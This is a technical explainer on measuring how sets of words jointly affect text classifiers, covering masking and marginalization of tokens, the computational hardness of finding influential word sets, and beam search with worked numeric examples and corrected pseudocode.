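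Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) found in *Robust Infidelity* that as they masked more words in a text, BERT's and RoBERTa's internal representations of it moved steadily away from those of ordinary texts. In one of their examples, a classifier rated "The beautiful images and solemn words" 99.1% positive. Replacing "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" with the unknown-word token lowered this to 71.7%, while deleting the same three words lowered it only to 88.0%. The measured joint effect of the three words is therefore about 27 percentage points with token replacement and 11 with deletion.

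Replacing more words then raised the score. With only "words" left, the score returned to about 95% by either method. The word "words" isn't strongly positive by itself, so this figure reflects how the classifier treats near-empty input.

Such distortions are a particular problem for interactions. If one replacement does negligible damage but two do noticeable damage, subtracting the single-word effects doesn't remove this damage, and it appears as an interaction between words that may be unrelated. Möbius coefficients are more exposed to this problem than E(S) because they build up from a text made only of replacements, while E(S) leaves most of a long text intact when S is small.

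### Averaging over likely substitutes

Kim and colleagues proposed input marginalization to keep the altered texts realistic. Their method tries many substitutes for a word and averages the classifier's outputs, giving more weight to words that fit the context. BERT supplies the weights. The experimenter masks the word, runs BERT, and reads off a probability for every token in its vocabulary V. For one token i in a text x,

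$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{\tilde{x}_i \in V} p(y \mid \tilde{x}_i, x_{-i})\; p(\tilde{x}_i \mid x_{-i})$$

where y is the class, x with the subscript −i is the text without token i, and the tilde marks a substitute. The first factor comes from the classifier and the second from BERT. Kim and colleagues then take the difference in log-odds between the original text and this average.

In the example with the comma, substituting "not" lowers the classifier's score to 0.457. But BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002, so it hardly affects the average. Over 500 sentences, words that human annotators tagged as neutral received an average score of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with padding.

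For two tokens the sum runs over pairs of substitutes:

$$p(y \mid x_{-i,j}) = \sum_{\tilde{x}_j \in V}\sum_{\tilde{x}_i \in V} p(y \mid \tilde{x}_i, \tilde{x}_j, x_{-i,j})\; p(\tilde{x}_i, \tilde{x}_j \mid x_{-i,j})$$

BERT gives probabilities for one position at a time, not for pairs, so Kim and colleagues split the last term in two:

$$p(\tilde{x}_i, \tilde{x}_j \mid x_{-i,j}) = p(\tilde{x}_j \mid x_{-i,j})\; p(\tilde{x}_i \mid \tilde{x}_j, x_{-i,j})$$

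The experimenter masks both words and reads the probabilities for the second one. They then insert a candidate for the second word, leave the first masked, and run BERT again. This works just as well for distant words as for neighbours, because BERT processes the whole text each time.

The calculation below uses invented numbers for the sentence about the plot, with only two candidates for each word. Each pair's probability is the product of the two probabilities before it.

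| Candidate for "moving" | Candidate for "gripping", given the first | Probability of the pair | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "happy" (0.6) | "clear" (0.7) | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| "happy" (0.6) | "dull" (0.3) | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| "sad" (0.4) | "clear" (0.5) | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| "sad" (0.4) | "dull" (0.5) | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The weighted average is 0.52. If the original sentence scores 0.95, the joint effect is 0.43 in probability.

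The full sum soon becomes impossible to compute, because the number of classifier runs is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the number of replaced tokens. With BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, replacing one token takes 30,522 runs and replacing two takes about 930 million. Kim and colleagues therefore drop candidates with a probability below 0.00001 and rescale the remaining probabilities. Pham and colleagues reached the same conclusions using only the ten most likely candidates, which accounted for 81% to 92% of the probability on their three datasets. Even with ten candidates per word, replacing one set of three words takes 1,000 classifier runs and 111 BERT runs.

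Random sampling keeps the number of runs manageable for larger sets of words. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, drew ten filled-in texts per input, regardless of how many words were missing. The method was still more than ten times slower than any other they tried.

A quick way to replace two words is to mask both, run BERT once, and fill each gap independently. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (Torroba Hennigen and Kim, 2023) tested how well this predicts the real pair of words, measured by perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between, so lower is better. For random pairs of words in short sentences, independent filling scored 19.0 and the best method 12.7. For adjacent pairs, the scores were 74.7 and 21.6, so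 independent filling loses less accuracy when the words are far apart.

Filling one gap after another is better in principle, but the order can matter. A joint distribution gives a pair of words the same probability whichever word comes first. BERT's probabilities can differ between the two orders. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) explains that this is because BERT can produce many more probabilities than a single joint distribution can satisfy. In a toy example from *CONTESTS* (2024), one order gives a pair a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the other gives it 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

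### Words that predict each other

Realistic substitutes, unlike strange ones, can hide the effect of a predictable word. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT fills in "hot" with a probability of 0.9997. The average over substitutes is then almost exactly the original score, so "hot" gets an effect of nearly zero however the classifier uses it. Pham and colleagues gave the classifier's last layer random weights three times, and the estimated effects of such words stayed near zero each time. This affects many words, since BERT guessed the missing word correctly between 49% and 65% of the time.

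Replacing words together can solve this. With "hot", "air" and "balloons" all masked, the remaining text no longer makes them easy to predict. Janzing and colleagues give an exact example, a function that returns the first of two equal inputs. Suppose both inputs are 1. Redrawing the first to match the second always gives 1 again, so the measured effect is zero. Redrawing only the second also has no effect. Redrawing both together lowers the expected output to 1/2, so the joint effect is 1/2.

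So averaging can create an interaction where the classifier has none. The function uses only one of its inputs, and the 1/2 comes entirely from the correlation between the inputs. A large interaction found this way may only mean that the words often occur together.

Pham and colleagues found no evidence on three datasets that marginalizing a single word is better than deleting it. They showed that earlier tests had favoured marginalization because they evaluated the scores by replacing the top-ranked words with BERT's suggestions, the same operation that had produced marginalization's scores. When the test used deletion instead, deletion came out best and marginalization worst.

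The results were more favourable when many words were replaced at once. LIME deletes about half the words in each altered copy, and Pham and colleagues filled those gaps with BERT's most likely words. They then removed the words that each version of LIME ranked highest, retrained the classifier, and measured its accuracy. In every such test, the words picked by the version with realistic substitutes were slightly more useful to the classifier, though they didn't agree better with human annotations.

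### Comparing replacement methods on BERT and RoBERTa

Hase and colleagues ran the best-known comparison. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of two datasets, SST-2 and SNLI. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, and SNLI contains pairs of sentences for which a model must judge whether one follows from the other. Each training run used a different random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of its training data. The researchers then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in five ways and measured accuracy. Because every method removed tokens at random in the same proportions, the researchers attributed differences in accuracy between methods to how strange the altered inputs were.

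The mask token and the attention mask did best. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT on SNLI and up to 5.5 points for RoBERTa. Deletion was up to 4.7 points behind the attention mask for RoBERTa on SST-2, and the zero embedding was up to 10.5 points behind the mask token for BERT. Marginalizing was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is surprising because it was the only method designed to produce realistic text.

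Two features of the experiment probably exaggerate that last gap. For every other method, Hase and colleagues removed ten random selections of tokens from each input and took a majority vote of the predictions. Marginalizing takes so much computation that they used only one selection, so voting couldn't reduce its errors. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of strangeness. If BERT replaces the removed tokens in a positive review with fluent criticism, the classifier should label the result negative, but this counts as an error.

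The researchers' main remedy was a training method they call counterfactual training. For each text in a batch, they added a copy with the same label that kept only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. This raised accuracy on altered inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between methods, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets.

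Measured effects changed too. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, a random search for the passage words whose removal does most damage found drops averaging 55.8 points in ordinary classifiers. In retrained ones the same search found 31.6. (The paper's comparison of search methods comes later.)

### Whose behaviour does the effect describe?

Hase and colleagues concede that there is no doubt that a fixed classifier's score fell because the experimenter changed the words. A model that had seen such strange inputs in training would respond differently, but it would be a different model, so they don't think this alone makes strange inputs a problem.

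They object that people expect an explanation to show what a model learned, but an effect measured with the mask token partly reflects the model's random starting weights. If someone trains BERT to rate single words from a sentiment dictionary and then measures each word's effect this way, every effect is the word's score minus the score of a lone mask. No mask appeared in the training data, so the data did not determine the mask's score. That score depends on the random seed and on the model prior, meaning the tendencies that come from the network's design and training settings. A different seed could shift every word's effect by the same amount, even if the classifier had learned the same things about the words.

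Both points are correct, and which one matters depends on the purpose. An auditor of a classifier already in use wants to know how that classifier responds, accidents included. But users don't send it mask tokens, so an accident that appears only with masks is little evidence of how it handles real texts. Someone who wants to know what the model learned from the training data should repeat the measurement over several seeds.

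Retraining has the opposite weakness, because the measured effects describe the retrained classifier rather than the original. This isn't a problem for people who build their own model and plan for the measurement from the start. Madsen and colleagues do this by masking a random share of tokens, from none to all, in half of each training batch. They also test statistically whether the network's internal values on a masked text look like those on masked validation texts. The test can detect a mismatch but can't rule one out. Retraining is usually impossible for models available only through a company's interface, as *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) notes.

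### Language models without a mask token

Most large language models are decoder-only, so they process text from left to right and learn by predicting the next token. They usually have no trained mask token, and according to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), they have never learned to treat zero embeddings or padding as missing information. The paper's model is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked positions, so a mask is a normal input for it.

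Papers differ in what they replace words with. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a mask token to study interactions in large language models and states that this avoids out-of-distribution artifacts. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces words with whitespace.

The best direct test casts doubt on such substitutions. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest, removed or replaced the other 80%, and measured how much of the prediction remained. They did the same with 50 random selections of equal size. An explanation's win rate is the share of random selections it beats, so 50% is chance level. For GPT-2 on film reviews, explanations based on attention weights had a win rate of 59.8% when the other tokens were deleted, but only about 13% when they were replaced with unknown-word or padding tokens.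 A result so far below chance suggests that the substitute tokens disrupted the model.

Basu and Chakraborty then compared deletion with substitutes taken from other texts in the same dataset, leaving out words that give away the label. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Three of the results for attention-based explanations were:

| Model and task | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with substitutes |
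|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |

The first row is the extreme case. On short texts, the median gap was only 1.7 points, and the choice of method changed the overall verdict in 5 of 28 comparisons. On long reviews, substituting words usually gave a higher figure than deleting them, probably because deleting four-fifths of a long text leaves very little of it. Replacing two words changes a text much less, so the gaps are likely to be smaller for small word sets.

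Deleting words affects these models even when the words seem to carry no meaning. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that removing articles, punctuation or other common function words lowered language models' scores on tests of knowledge and long-text reasoning, even when the only words removed were ones GPT-4 judged safe to remove.

An attention mask hides a token without leaving a gap or inserting a foreign token. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks every later position from attending to the hidden token, so the tokenization and all positions stay the same. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses the same method for a model that reads both images and text, on the grounds that any substitute adds its own signal.

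The choice of filler doesn't always change the conclusion. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) repeated its comparison of attribution methods on three families of language models, using padding tokens instead of zero embeddings. Its own methods still came first or tied for first in all 12 tests. The paper doesn't use tokens that mark the start or end of a text as fillers, because models tend to attend heavily to them.

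Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two replacement methods and comparing every result with random selections of the same number of words. For the sentence about the plot, this means testing both deletion and substitution on "gripping" and "moving", then on random pairs such as "plot" and "scene". If the random pairs lower the score almost as much, most of the measured effect comes from damaging the sentence rather than removing the praise. In their experiments, this check multiplied the computation by 50.

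## The number of word sets and how beam search limits it

Measuring the joint effect of one word set takes at least one run of the classifier, whatever replaces the removed words. This is not a problem when the experimenter already knows which words to test. Usually the experimenter doesn't know, and even a short text contains too many word sets to test them all.

### Counting the sets

Each word is either in a set or not, so n words form 2^n sets, including the empty one. The number of sets with exactly k words is

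$$\binom{n}{k} = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}$$

| Words in the text | Pairs | Triples | Sets of five | All sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 15,504 | about 1 million |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | 2.1 million | about 10^15 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 1,313,400 | 2.5 billion | about 10^60 |

At 1,000 runs per second and one run per set, testing a 200-word review would take 20 seconds for all pairs of words, 22 minutes for all triples and 29 days for all sets of five. Averaging over ten sampled substitutes multiplies these times by ten. Computing interactions requires no extra runs if the experimenter stores the results for smaller sets, because the interaction of a triple depends only on the effects of the triple, its three pairs and its three words.

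Someone who can only run the classifier may have to try every set. For example, a classifier's output might change only when five particular words are missing and all the others are present. Every other run would return the same score, so no result would show where to look next, and the search could take all 2.5 billion runs. Scores from real classifiers are usually more informative. Beam search relies on this, because it can only find a large set by extending smaller sets that already have noticeable effects.

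### Which searches are provably hard

A method that inspects the network's weights might do better than trial and error. It can for a linear classifier, because each word adds a fixed amount to the score regardless of the other words. The k words with the largest individual effects therefore form the k-word set with the largest joint effect.

Complexity theory gives reasons to doubt that any such shortcut always works for neural networks. Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one is slow. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one NP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm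 exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers whose input features and outputs are all 0 or 1. The neural networks they studied use ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged.

| Question | Linear classifier | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
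| Can changing at most k features change the label? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer features guarantee the label, whatever the others are? | polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this particular set of features guarantee the label? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |

In a coNP problem, a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is "no". Here, a single replacement that changes the label proves that a set of words doesn't guarantee that label. Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP, contains the problems that would be in NP if the computer could also get instant answers to any NP question.

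The question in the top row closely matches the search for word sets. A feature with the value 1 can only change to 0, just as a word with one fixed replacement can only change to that replacement.

The hardness proof uses vertex cover, a graph problem. On a road map, the problem is to find the smallest set of junctions that includes at least one end of every road. The proof gives each junction an input that starts at 0 and builds a neural network that outputs 1 only if every road has a 1 at one or both ends. ReLU units can do this because ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a and b" and ReLU(1 − a) computes "not a", which together are enough to build "or". The label changes exactly when the changed inputs cover all the roads, so an algorithm that always found the smallest label-changing set would solve vertex cover, which is NP-complete.

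The result also applies to finding the set with the largest joint effect. With two classes, if any set of at most k words changes the label, then the set of at most k words that lowers the score most also changes it. Finding that set would therefore answer the question in the top row with one more run of the classifier. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) likewise describes choosing the most damaging limited set of word substitutions as NP-hard in general.

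In these theorems, k is part of the input rather than fixed. If k is always 3, trying every triple takes a number of runs proportional to n³, which is polynomial but may still be too many. The exponent doesn't have to grow with k for every problem. For example, a known algorithm solves vertex cover in time proportional to 2^k times the size of the graph. Barceló and colleagues give evidence that finding label-changing sets is harder. Under assumptions like P ≠ NP, the exponent has to grow with k for networks with limited-precision weights once they have six layers. They also show, under one of those assumptions, that the problem is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six.

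#### Sets that preserve the label

The second row of the table covers sufficient sets, which preserve the label when other words change. In this row, the label must survive every possible replacement of those words. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) shows how the difficulty depends on the replacement method. If a fixed filler such as the mask token replaces the other words, deciding whether k words can be sufficient is NP-complete. If the substitutes come from a probability distribution, the problem is hard for NP^PP, a class that combines searching with counting. If every replacement has to preserve the label, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as in the table. The paper's results also cover inputs that can take any numerical value.

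The proof for a fixed filler starts from the problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" and "false" for a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Each variable becomes a word, which is kept if the variable is true and replaced by the filler if it is false. A quick check first rules out the case where making every variable true is a solution. The classifier outputs 1 if the formula is true or if every word is kept. Some set of words smaller than the whole text then preserves the output exactly when the formula has a solution.

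The paper states that it is NP-hard even to guarantee a sufficient set close to the smallest size. For any ε above zero, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a sufficient set within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest, unless P = NP. For a text of n = 200 words and ε = 0.1, that factor is about 118, so the guarantee is hardly better than keeping the whole text.

The printed proof of this bound for fixed fillers has a gap. It maps the largest clique in a graph, meaning the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, to the words that a filler may replace. The words to keep are then the points outside the clique, which form a vertex cover of the missing connections. A simple algorithm always finds a vertex cover at most twice the smallest size, so the difficulty of approximating cliques does not carry over to these sets of kept words.

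The bound is still correct, and can be proved by adding many extra words to the logical-formula construction. The extra words don't affect the classifier's output unless every word in the text is in place. A small set of words is sufficient if the formula has a solution; otherwise, only the whole text is sufficient. An algorithm with a better approximation factor could distinguish these cases and so determine whether the formula has a solution.

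#### Even easier questions are hard

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) proves that deciding whether any label-changing set exists is NP-hard for neural networks, even when each word has only one possible replacement. One run with every word replaced doesn't settle the question, because replacing only some of the words may change the label even if replacing all of them doesn't. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within any factor of the smallest, since its answer would reveal whether one exists. The paper states the same limit for sufficient sets, but that can't be literally right. The whole text is always sufficient, and it is at most n times as large as the smallest non-empty sufficient set, where n is the number of words.

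A more modest aim is to find a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set. This is also NP-hard, and the obvious method, deleting one word at a time until any further deletion would change the prediction, can fail. With the invented scores for "Her acting never fails to impress", deleting either "never" or "fails" alone makes the prediction negative, so the method keeps both words. Yet deleting both keeps the prediction positive, with a score of 0.80.

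The same paper shows that deleting features one at a time does find a set that can't be reduced further when a set's value is its average effect over many inputs, because adding features can never lower that value. This suits tables where each column has a fixed meaning. It's less useful for text, because the seventh word of one review is unrelated to the seventh word of another.

#### What the theorems leave open

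All these theorems concern the worst case. The proofs use networks built to encode difficult puzzles, which sentiment classifiers aren't trained to do. Bassan, Eliav and Gur note that the limits don't directly apply to the running time of heuristics, which usually give good answers but don't guarantee them.

Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) reviewed published results on finding the smallest change that alters a prediction in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. They found that the problem is hard for most single models, with exceptions such as decision trees, and for combinations of several models. Requiring the changed input to be plausible also seems to make the problem hard, which matters if the altered text should read naturally.

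An effect is submodular if each added word contributes less as the set grows. If the effect also never falls when a word joins the set, adding the best word at each step achieves at least 63% of the largest possible effect. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) contains a proof of submodularity for some text classifiers under simplifying assumptions. Redundant words violate submodularity. In the first film example, replacing "interesting" lowers the score by 0.05 if "important" is still there and by 0.61 if it isn't.

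### Choosing the candidates

To limit the search, Song and colleagues first filter the text down to a list of candidates. They then combine the candidates using beam search, which keeps only the best few sets of each size.

The filter uses integrated gradients, which add up the classifier's gradients on the way from an all-zero embedding to the real one. A computer can't evaluate this integral exactly for a large network, so Song and colleagues approximate it with 50 equal steps:

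$$IG_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{j}{50}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

For F(x) = x² between 0 and 1, this formula gives 1.02 instead of the exact answer, 1. A 2% error hardly matters for a rough ranking.

The result is a list of numbers for each token, one for each number in its embedding. The filter combines them into a single score using the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, 0.3 and −0.4 give a score of 0.5, while adding them would give −0.1. The norm measures how strongly a word affects the output but not in which direction. This suits a filter that should also keep words opposing the prediction, but the scores no longer add up to the difference in output.

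The next step averages each word's scores over all its appearances in the training texts. If word w appears c(w) times, its score is

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{1}{c(w)}\sum_{j=1}^{c(w)} \lVert IG_{w,j} \rVert_2$$

The top 20% of words by this score form one list for the whole dataset. A text's candidates are the words it shares with that list. A text of 200 words could therefore have many more or fewer than 40 candidates.

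Because the filter averages a word's scores, a word that appears once in the training texts can make the list with a single high score, while a common word needs high scores in many places. The average also ignores context, so "moving" has the same score in "a moving ending" and "a moving van". The filter doesn't reliably remove words with little meaning. In one of Song and colleagues' examples from film reviews, the search returned sets containing "and" and "something", so both words must have been on the list.

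A filter could instead score words in the text at hand. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on translation systems that does this. The attack uses gradients to shortlist changes to one text, then measures the effect of each shortlisted change directly. Gradients make the first step quick, and the direct measurements correct the gradients' errors for the shortlisted changes.

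### Growing the sets

The search works on one text at a time. Its two settings are the beam width K, which is the number of sets it keeps after each round, and the depth L, which is the largest number of words in a set. Song and colleagues use K = 2 and L = 3.

1. Treat each candidate word as a set of one.
2. Replace each set's words with antonyms, or with the mask token where a word has no antonym, and run the classifier on the result.
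3. Rank the sets by how far the output moves from the output for the original text, and keep the best K.
4. Add those K sets to the list of results.
5. Extend each of the K sets by every candidate word that it doesn't already contain, and go back to step 2 with the larger sets.
6. Stop once the sets contain L words, rank all the sets in the list of results together, and return the best ones.

With K = 1, beam search becomes greedy search, which extends only the best set in each round. A larger K allows more sets to be extended. The words in a set can be anywhere in the text, because step 5 does not require them to be neighbours. Step 2 mixes antonyms and masks, so words with antonyms may rank higher simply because the test changes them more.

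Song and colleagues chose K = 2 and L = 3 to limit the computation while still considering a reasonable range of sets. Their parameter tests covered the weight of a training loss and the number of word sets used in training, but not the beam width.

### What the search costs

Suppose there are m candidates. The first round scores m sets. At the end of the round for sets of size l, at most K sets survive, and each can take any of the m − l candidates it doesn't yet contain. The next round therefore scores at most K(m − l) sets. Adding up the rounds gives the largest possible number of runs:

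$$m + K\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}(m-l)$$

With K = 2 and L = 3, this is m + 2(m − 1) + 2(m − 2) runs, plus one for the unchanged text.

| Candidates | Beam search, K = 2, L = 3 | All sets of up to three words |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 | 175 |
| 40 | 194 | 10,700 |

The number of runs beam search needs grows in proportion to the number of candidates, while trying every set of up to three words takes a number of runs that grows roughly with the cube of that number. With only ten candidates, beam search saves 131 runs, too few to justify the risk of missing the strongest set, so trying every set makes more sense for short texts. With 40 candidates, a wider beam is also practical, since K = 10 needs at most 810 runs, less than a tenth of the number in the full search.

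A 200-word text has 1,333,500 sets of up to three words. Filtering it to 40 candidate words leaves 10,700 sets, 125 times fewer, and beam search then cuts the number of runs by another factor of 55.

The filter itself also takes computation, however. Song and colleagues' largest training set has 67,349 texts, so 50 steps for each text means about 3.4 million gradient computations. Each takes roughly as much work as three ordinary runs, so the filter takes the equivalent of 150 runs per training text. Beam search on all the words of a 50-word text would take at most 244 runs. Filtering the text to ten candidates first takes the equivalent of 150 + 44 = 194 runs, a small saving. For a 200-word text with 40 candidates, the same comparison is 994 runs without the filter and 344 with it. The filter saves more if many searches reuse its list, because it runs only once per trained classifier.

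The sets within one round don't depend on each other, so a computer can process them in large batches. Only the L rounds have to run in order. Long texts still take a long time to process. When Song and colleagues tested how well their classifiers resisted word-replacement attacks, they left out four collections of product reviews. They estimated that the search on these longer texts would take more than 24 hours on four graphics processors.

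### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gives the sentence "Superb acting and a witty script make this long film a joy" a 0.96 probability of being positive, and the filter leaves "joy", "superb", "witty", "script" and "long" as candidates. The table below gives invented joint effects of replacing words with masks. Each row is a set the search is extending, and each column is the word it adds.

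| Set so far | + "joy" | + "superb" | + "witty" | + "script" | + "long" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| "joy" | – | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| "superb" | 0.31 | – | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| "joy", "superb" | – | – | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| "joy", "witty" | – | 0.72 | – | 0.26 | 0.21 |

With K = 2, the search keeps "joy" and "superb" from the top row. "Long" has a negative effect because masking it makes the review slightly more positive.

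The search then extends both words. The best pairs are "joy" with "superb", at 0.31, and "joy" with "witty", at 0.24. The search didn't keep "witty" by itself in the first round, but it can still add "witty" to a set later because it draws from the whole candidate list.

Extending the two pairs produces the triple "joy", "superb", "witty", with an effect of 0.72. The classifier stays fairly confident if any one of these three words of praise remains, but its score drops sharply when all three are removed. The next best triple is "joy", "superb", "script", with an effect of 0.33.

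The list of results now contains six sets. In order of joint effect they are:

| Set | Joint effect |
|---|---|
| "joy", "superb", "witty" | 0.72 |
| "joy", "superb", "script" | 0.33 |
| "joy", "superb" | 0.31 |
| "joy", "witty" | 0.24 |
| "joy" | 0.09 |
| "superb" | 0.06 |

The formula gives a maximum of 19 runs for five candidates, but the search needs only 17 if the program stores its results, because two of the sets come up twice. The search reaches the pair "joy" and "superb" from each of the two words, and the triple of praise words from each of the two pairs. Trying every set of up to three words would take 25 runs.

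### Errors in the published description

The search pseudocode printed by Song and colleagues always returns an empty list. The list of results starts empty, and each round replaces it with its intersection with the newly kept sets, which is also empty. The step should use a union, which adds the new sets to the old ones. Their published examples contain word sets of different sizes, so this is probably a printing error and not a fault in the program they ran.

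#### The divergence formula

The formula that Song and colleagues call the Jensen–Shannon divergence is really a symmetrized Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in the two directions. For two classes, with a probability of p before the change and q after it, the formula reduces to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(p-q)\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

This is half the fall in probability multiplied by the fall in log-odds, which explains why the measure has no maximum.

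All of Song and colleagues' tasks have two classes, so the mistake can change the order of sets only when some of them raise the score. Suppose the original probability is 0.90, replacing one set raises it to 0.999, and replacing another lowers it to 0.65. The printed formula gives 0.233 for the rise and 0.197 for the fall, so the set that raises the probability ranks first. The Jensen–Shannon divergence gives 0.033 and 0.047, which reverses the order.

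For finding the words that support a prediction, the joint effect E(S) is simpler than either divergence and keeps the sign of the change.

#### Ranking sets of different sizes

The last step ranks single words, pairs and triples together by the size of the change, with no penalty for extra words. A triple can therefore rank above the pair it contains even if the third word has almost no influence. In the worked example, "script" adds only 0.02 to the effect of "joy" and "superb", but the triple still ranks second.

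The same thing happened in one of Song and colleagues' examples, a negative review of a coffee. The search returned "no", "purchase" and "recommend" first, then "choice", "no" and "recommend", and then just "no" and "recommend". All three sets contain "no" and "recommend", so the list is much less varied than it seems. Song and colleagues consider this overlap useful because their training method combines evidence from several similar sets. But it wastes places on the list for someone trying to find out which words matter.

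The research on sufficient sets avoids the problem by asking the opposite question. It fixes the result that a set must achieve and looks for the smallest set that achieves it. A search by joint effect can get a similar benefit by subtracting a small amount λ for each word:

$$E(S) - \lambda\,|S|$$

With λ = 0.05 in the worked example, the pair "joy" and "superb" scores 0.21 and the triple with "script" scores 0.18, so the pair now ranks above that triple. The triple of praise words stays first with 0.57. The penalty doesn't affect which sets beam search keeps in each round, because all the sets in a round are the same size.

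A reasonable value for λ is the average change in the joint effect from adding a randomly chosen word. An experimenter who doesn't want to choose a value can list the best set of each size separately, or compare each set with random sets of the same size. All three options also help correct for the damage that each extra replacement does to the sentence.

#### Corrected pseudocode

The version below makes these changes and also uses R for the number of sets returned. The published pseudocode uses L for both this number and the largest set size, so returning more sets also requires searching for larger ones.

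```
Input:  text x, candidate list C, beam width K, maximum size L,
        number of results R, penalty λ

full    ← classifier score for x
results ← empty list
current ← every set {w} with w in C

for size = 1 to L:
    for each S in current:
        E(S) ← full − score for x with the words in S replaced
    best    ← the K sets in current with the largest E(S)
    results ← results ∪ best
    if size < L:
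        current ← every set S ∪ {w} with S in best, w in C, w not in S
        remove duplicates from current

sort results by E(S) − λ·|S|, largest first
return the first R sets in results
```

The candidate list should contain positions in the text instead of words. Otherwise the program can't distinguish the three uses of "no" in the coffee review, which describe the flavour, the taste and the aroma. The program should also use the same replacement method for every position. The experimenter can find words that oppose the predicted class by reversing the sign of E(S) and running the search again.

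## When beam search finds the strongest set and when it misses it

Beam search extends only the best K sets from each round, so it leaves most sets of words in a text untested. Whether it finds the strongest set depends on how smaller parts of that set score.

### The path to a large set

Beam search reaches a set if its words can be added one at a time, in at least one order, so that each smaller set along the way ranks among the best K in its round. In the previous section's worked example, the search dropped "witty" in the first round but still reached the set of "joy", "superb" and "witty", because it kept "joy" and then "joy" with "superb".

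Beam search can find a strong set even when the smaller sets within it have small effects, as long as those effects are larger than those of competing sets. For example, replacing "joy" alone lowered the score by only 0.09, but replacing any other single word didn't lower it more. The search fails when parts of a strong set have no effect on their own.

### Three words of praise

In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful". Removing any one of the three words of praise can't change the prediction, because the other two remain. The table gives invented scores for a classifier that needs only one of the three. The full sentence scores 0.970, and a version with every word replaced scores 0.40.

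| Word set | Score without it | Joint effect | Score with only this set kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| "movie" | 0.966 | 0.004 | 0.42 |
| "is" | 0.967 | 0.003 | 0.40 |
| "great" | 0.969 | 0.001 | 0.96 |
| "superb" | 0.969 | 0.001 | 0.95 |
| "beautiful" | 0.970 | 0.000 | 0.95 |
| "movie", "is" | 0.963 | 0.007 | 0.42 |
| "great", "superb" | 0.967 | 0.003 | 0.97 |
| "movie", "is", "and" | 0.961 | 0.009 | 0.41 |
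| "great", "superb", "beautiful" | 0.410 | 0.560 | 0.97 |

With K = 2, the search keeps "movie" and "is" in the first round. Every later set contains at least one of them, so the search never tests the three words of praise together. It returns the set "movie", "is", "and", with an effect of 0.009, and misses an effect of 0.56.

Search researchers call such a flat stretch a plateau. The tiny differences on it probably come from how the classifier reacts to a slightly damaged sentence, so the first two rounds rank sets by noise. If this noise puts the words and pairs in random order, a search with K = 2 and L = 3 has a 13% chance of reaching the right triple with ten candidates and a 0.8% chance with 40.

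To be certain of reaching the triple, the beam must be wide enough to keep all but two of the possible pairs, because the search needs at least one of the triple's three pairs and these could rank last. That means keeping 43 of the 45 pairs with ten candidates, or 778 of the 780 pairs with 40. A redundant pair is easier to find, because the search has to keep only one of its two words in a single round. With ten candidates and K = 2, this happens by chance 38% of the time.

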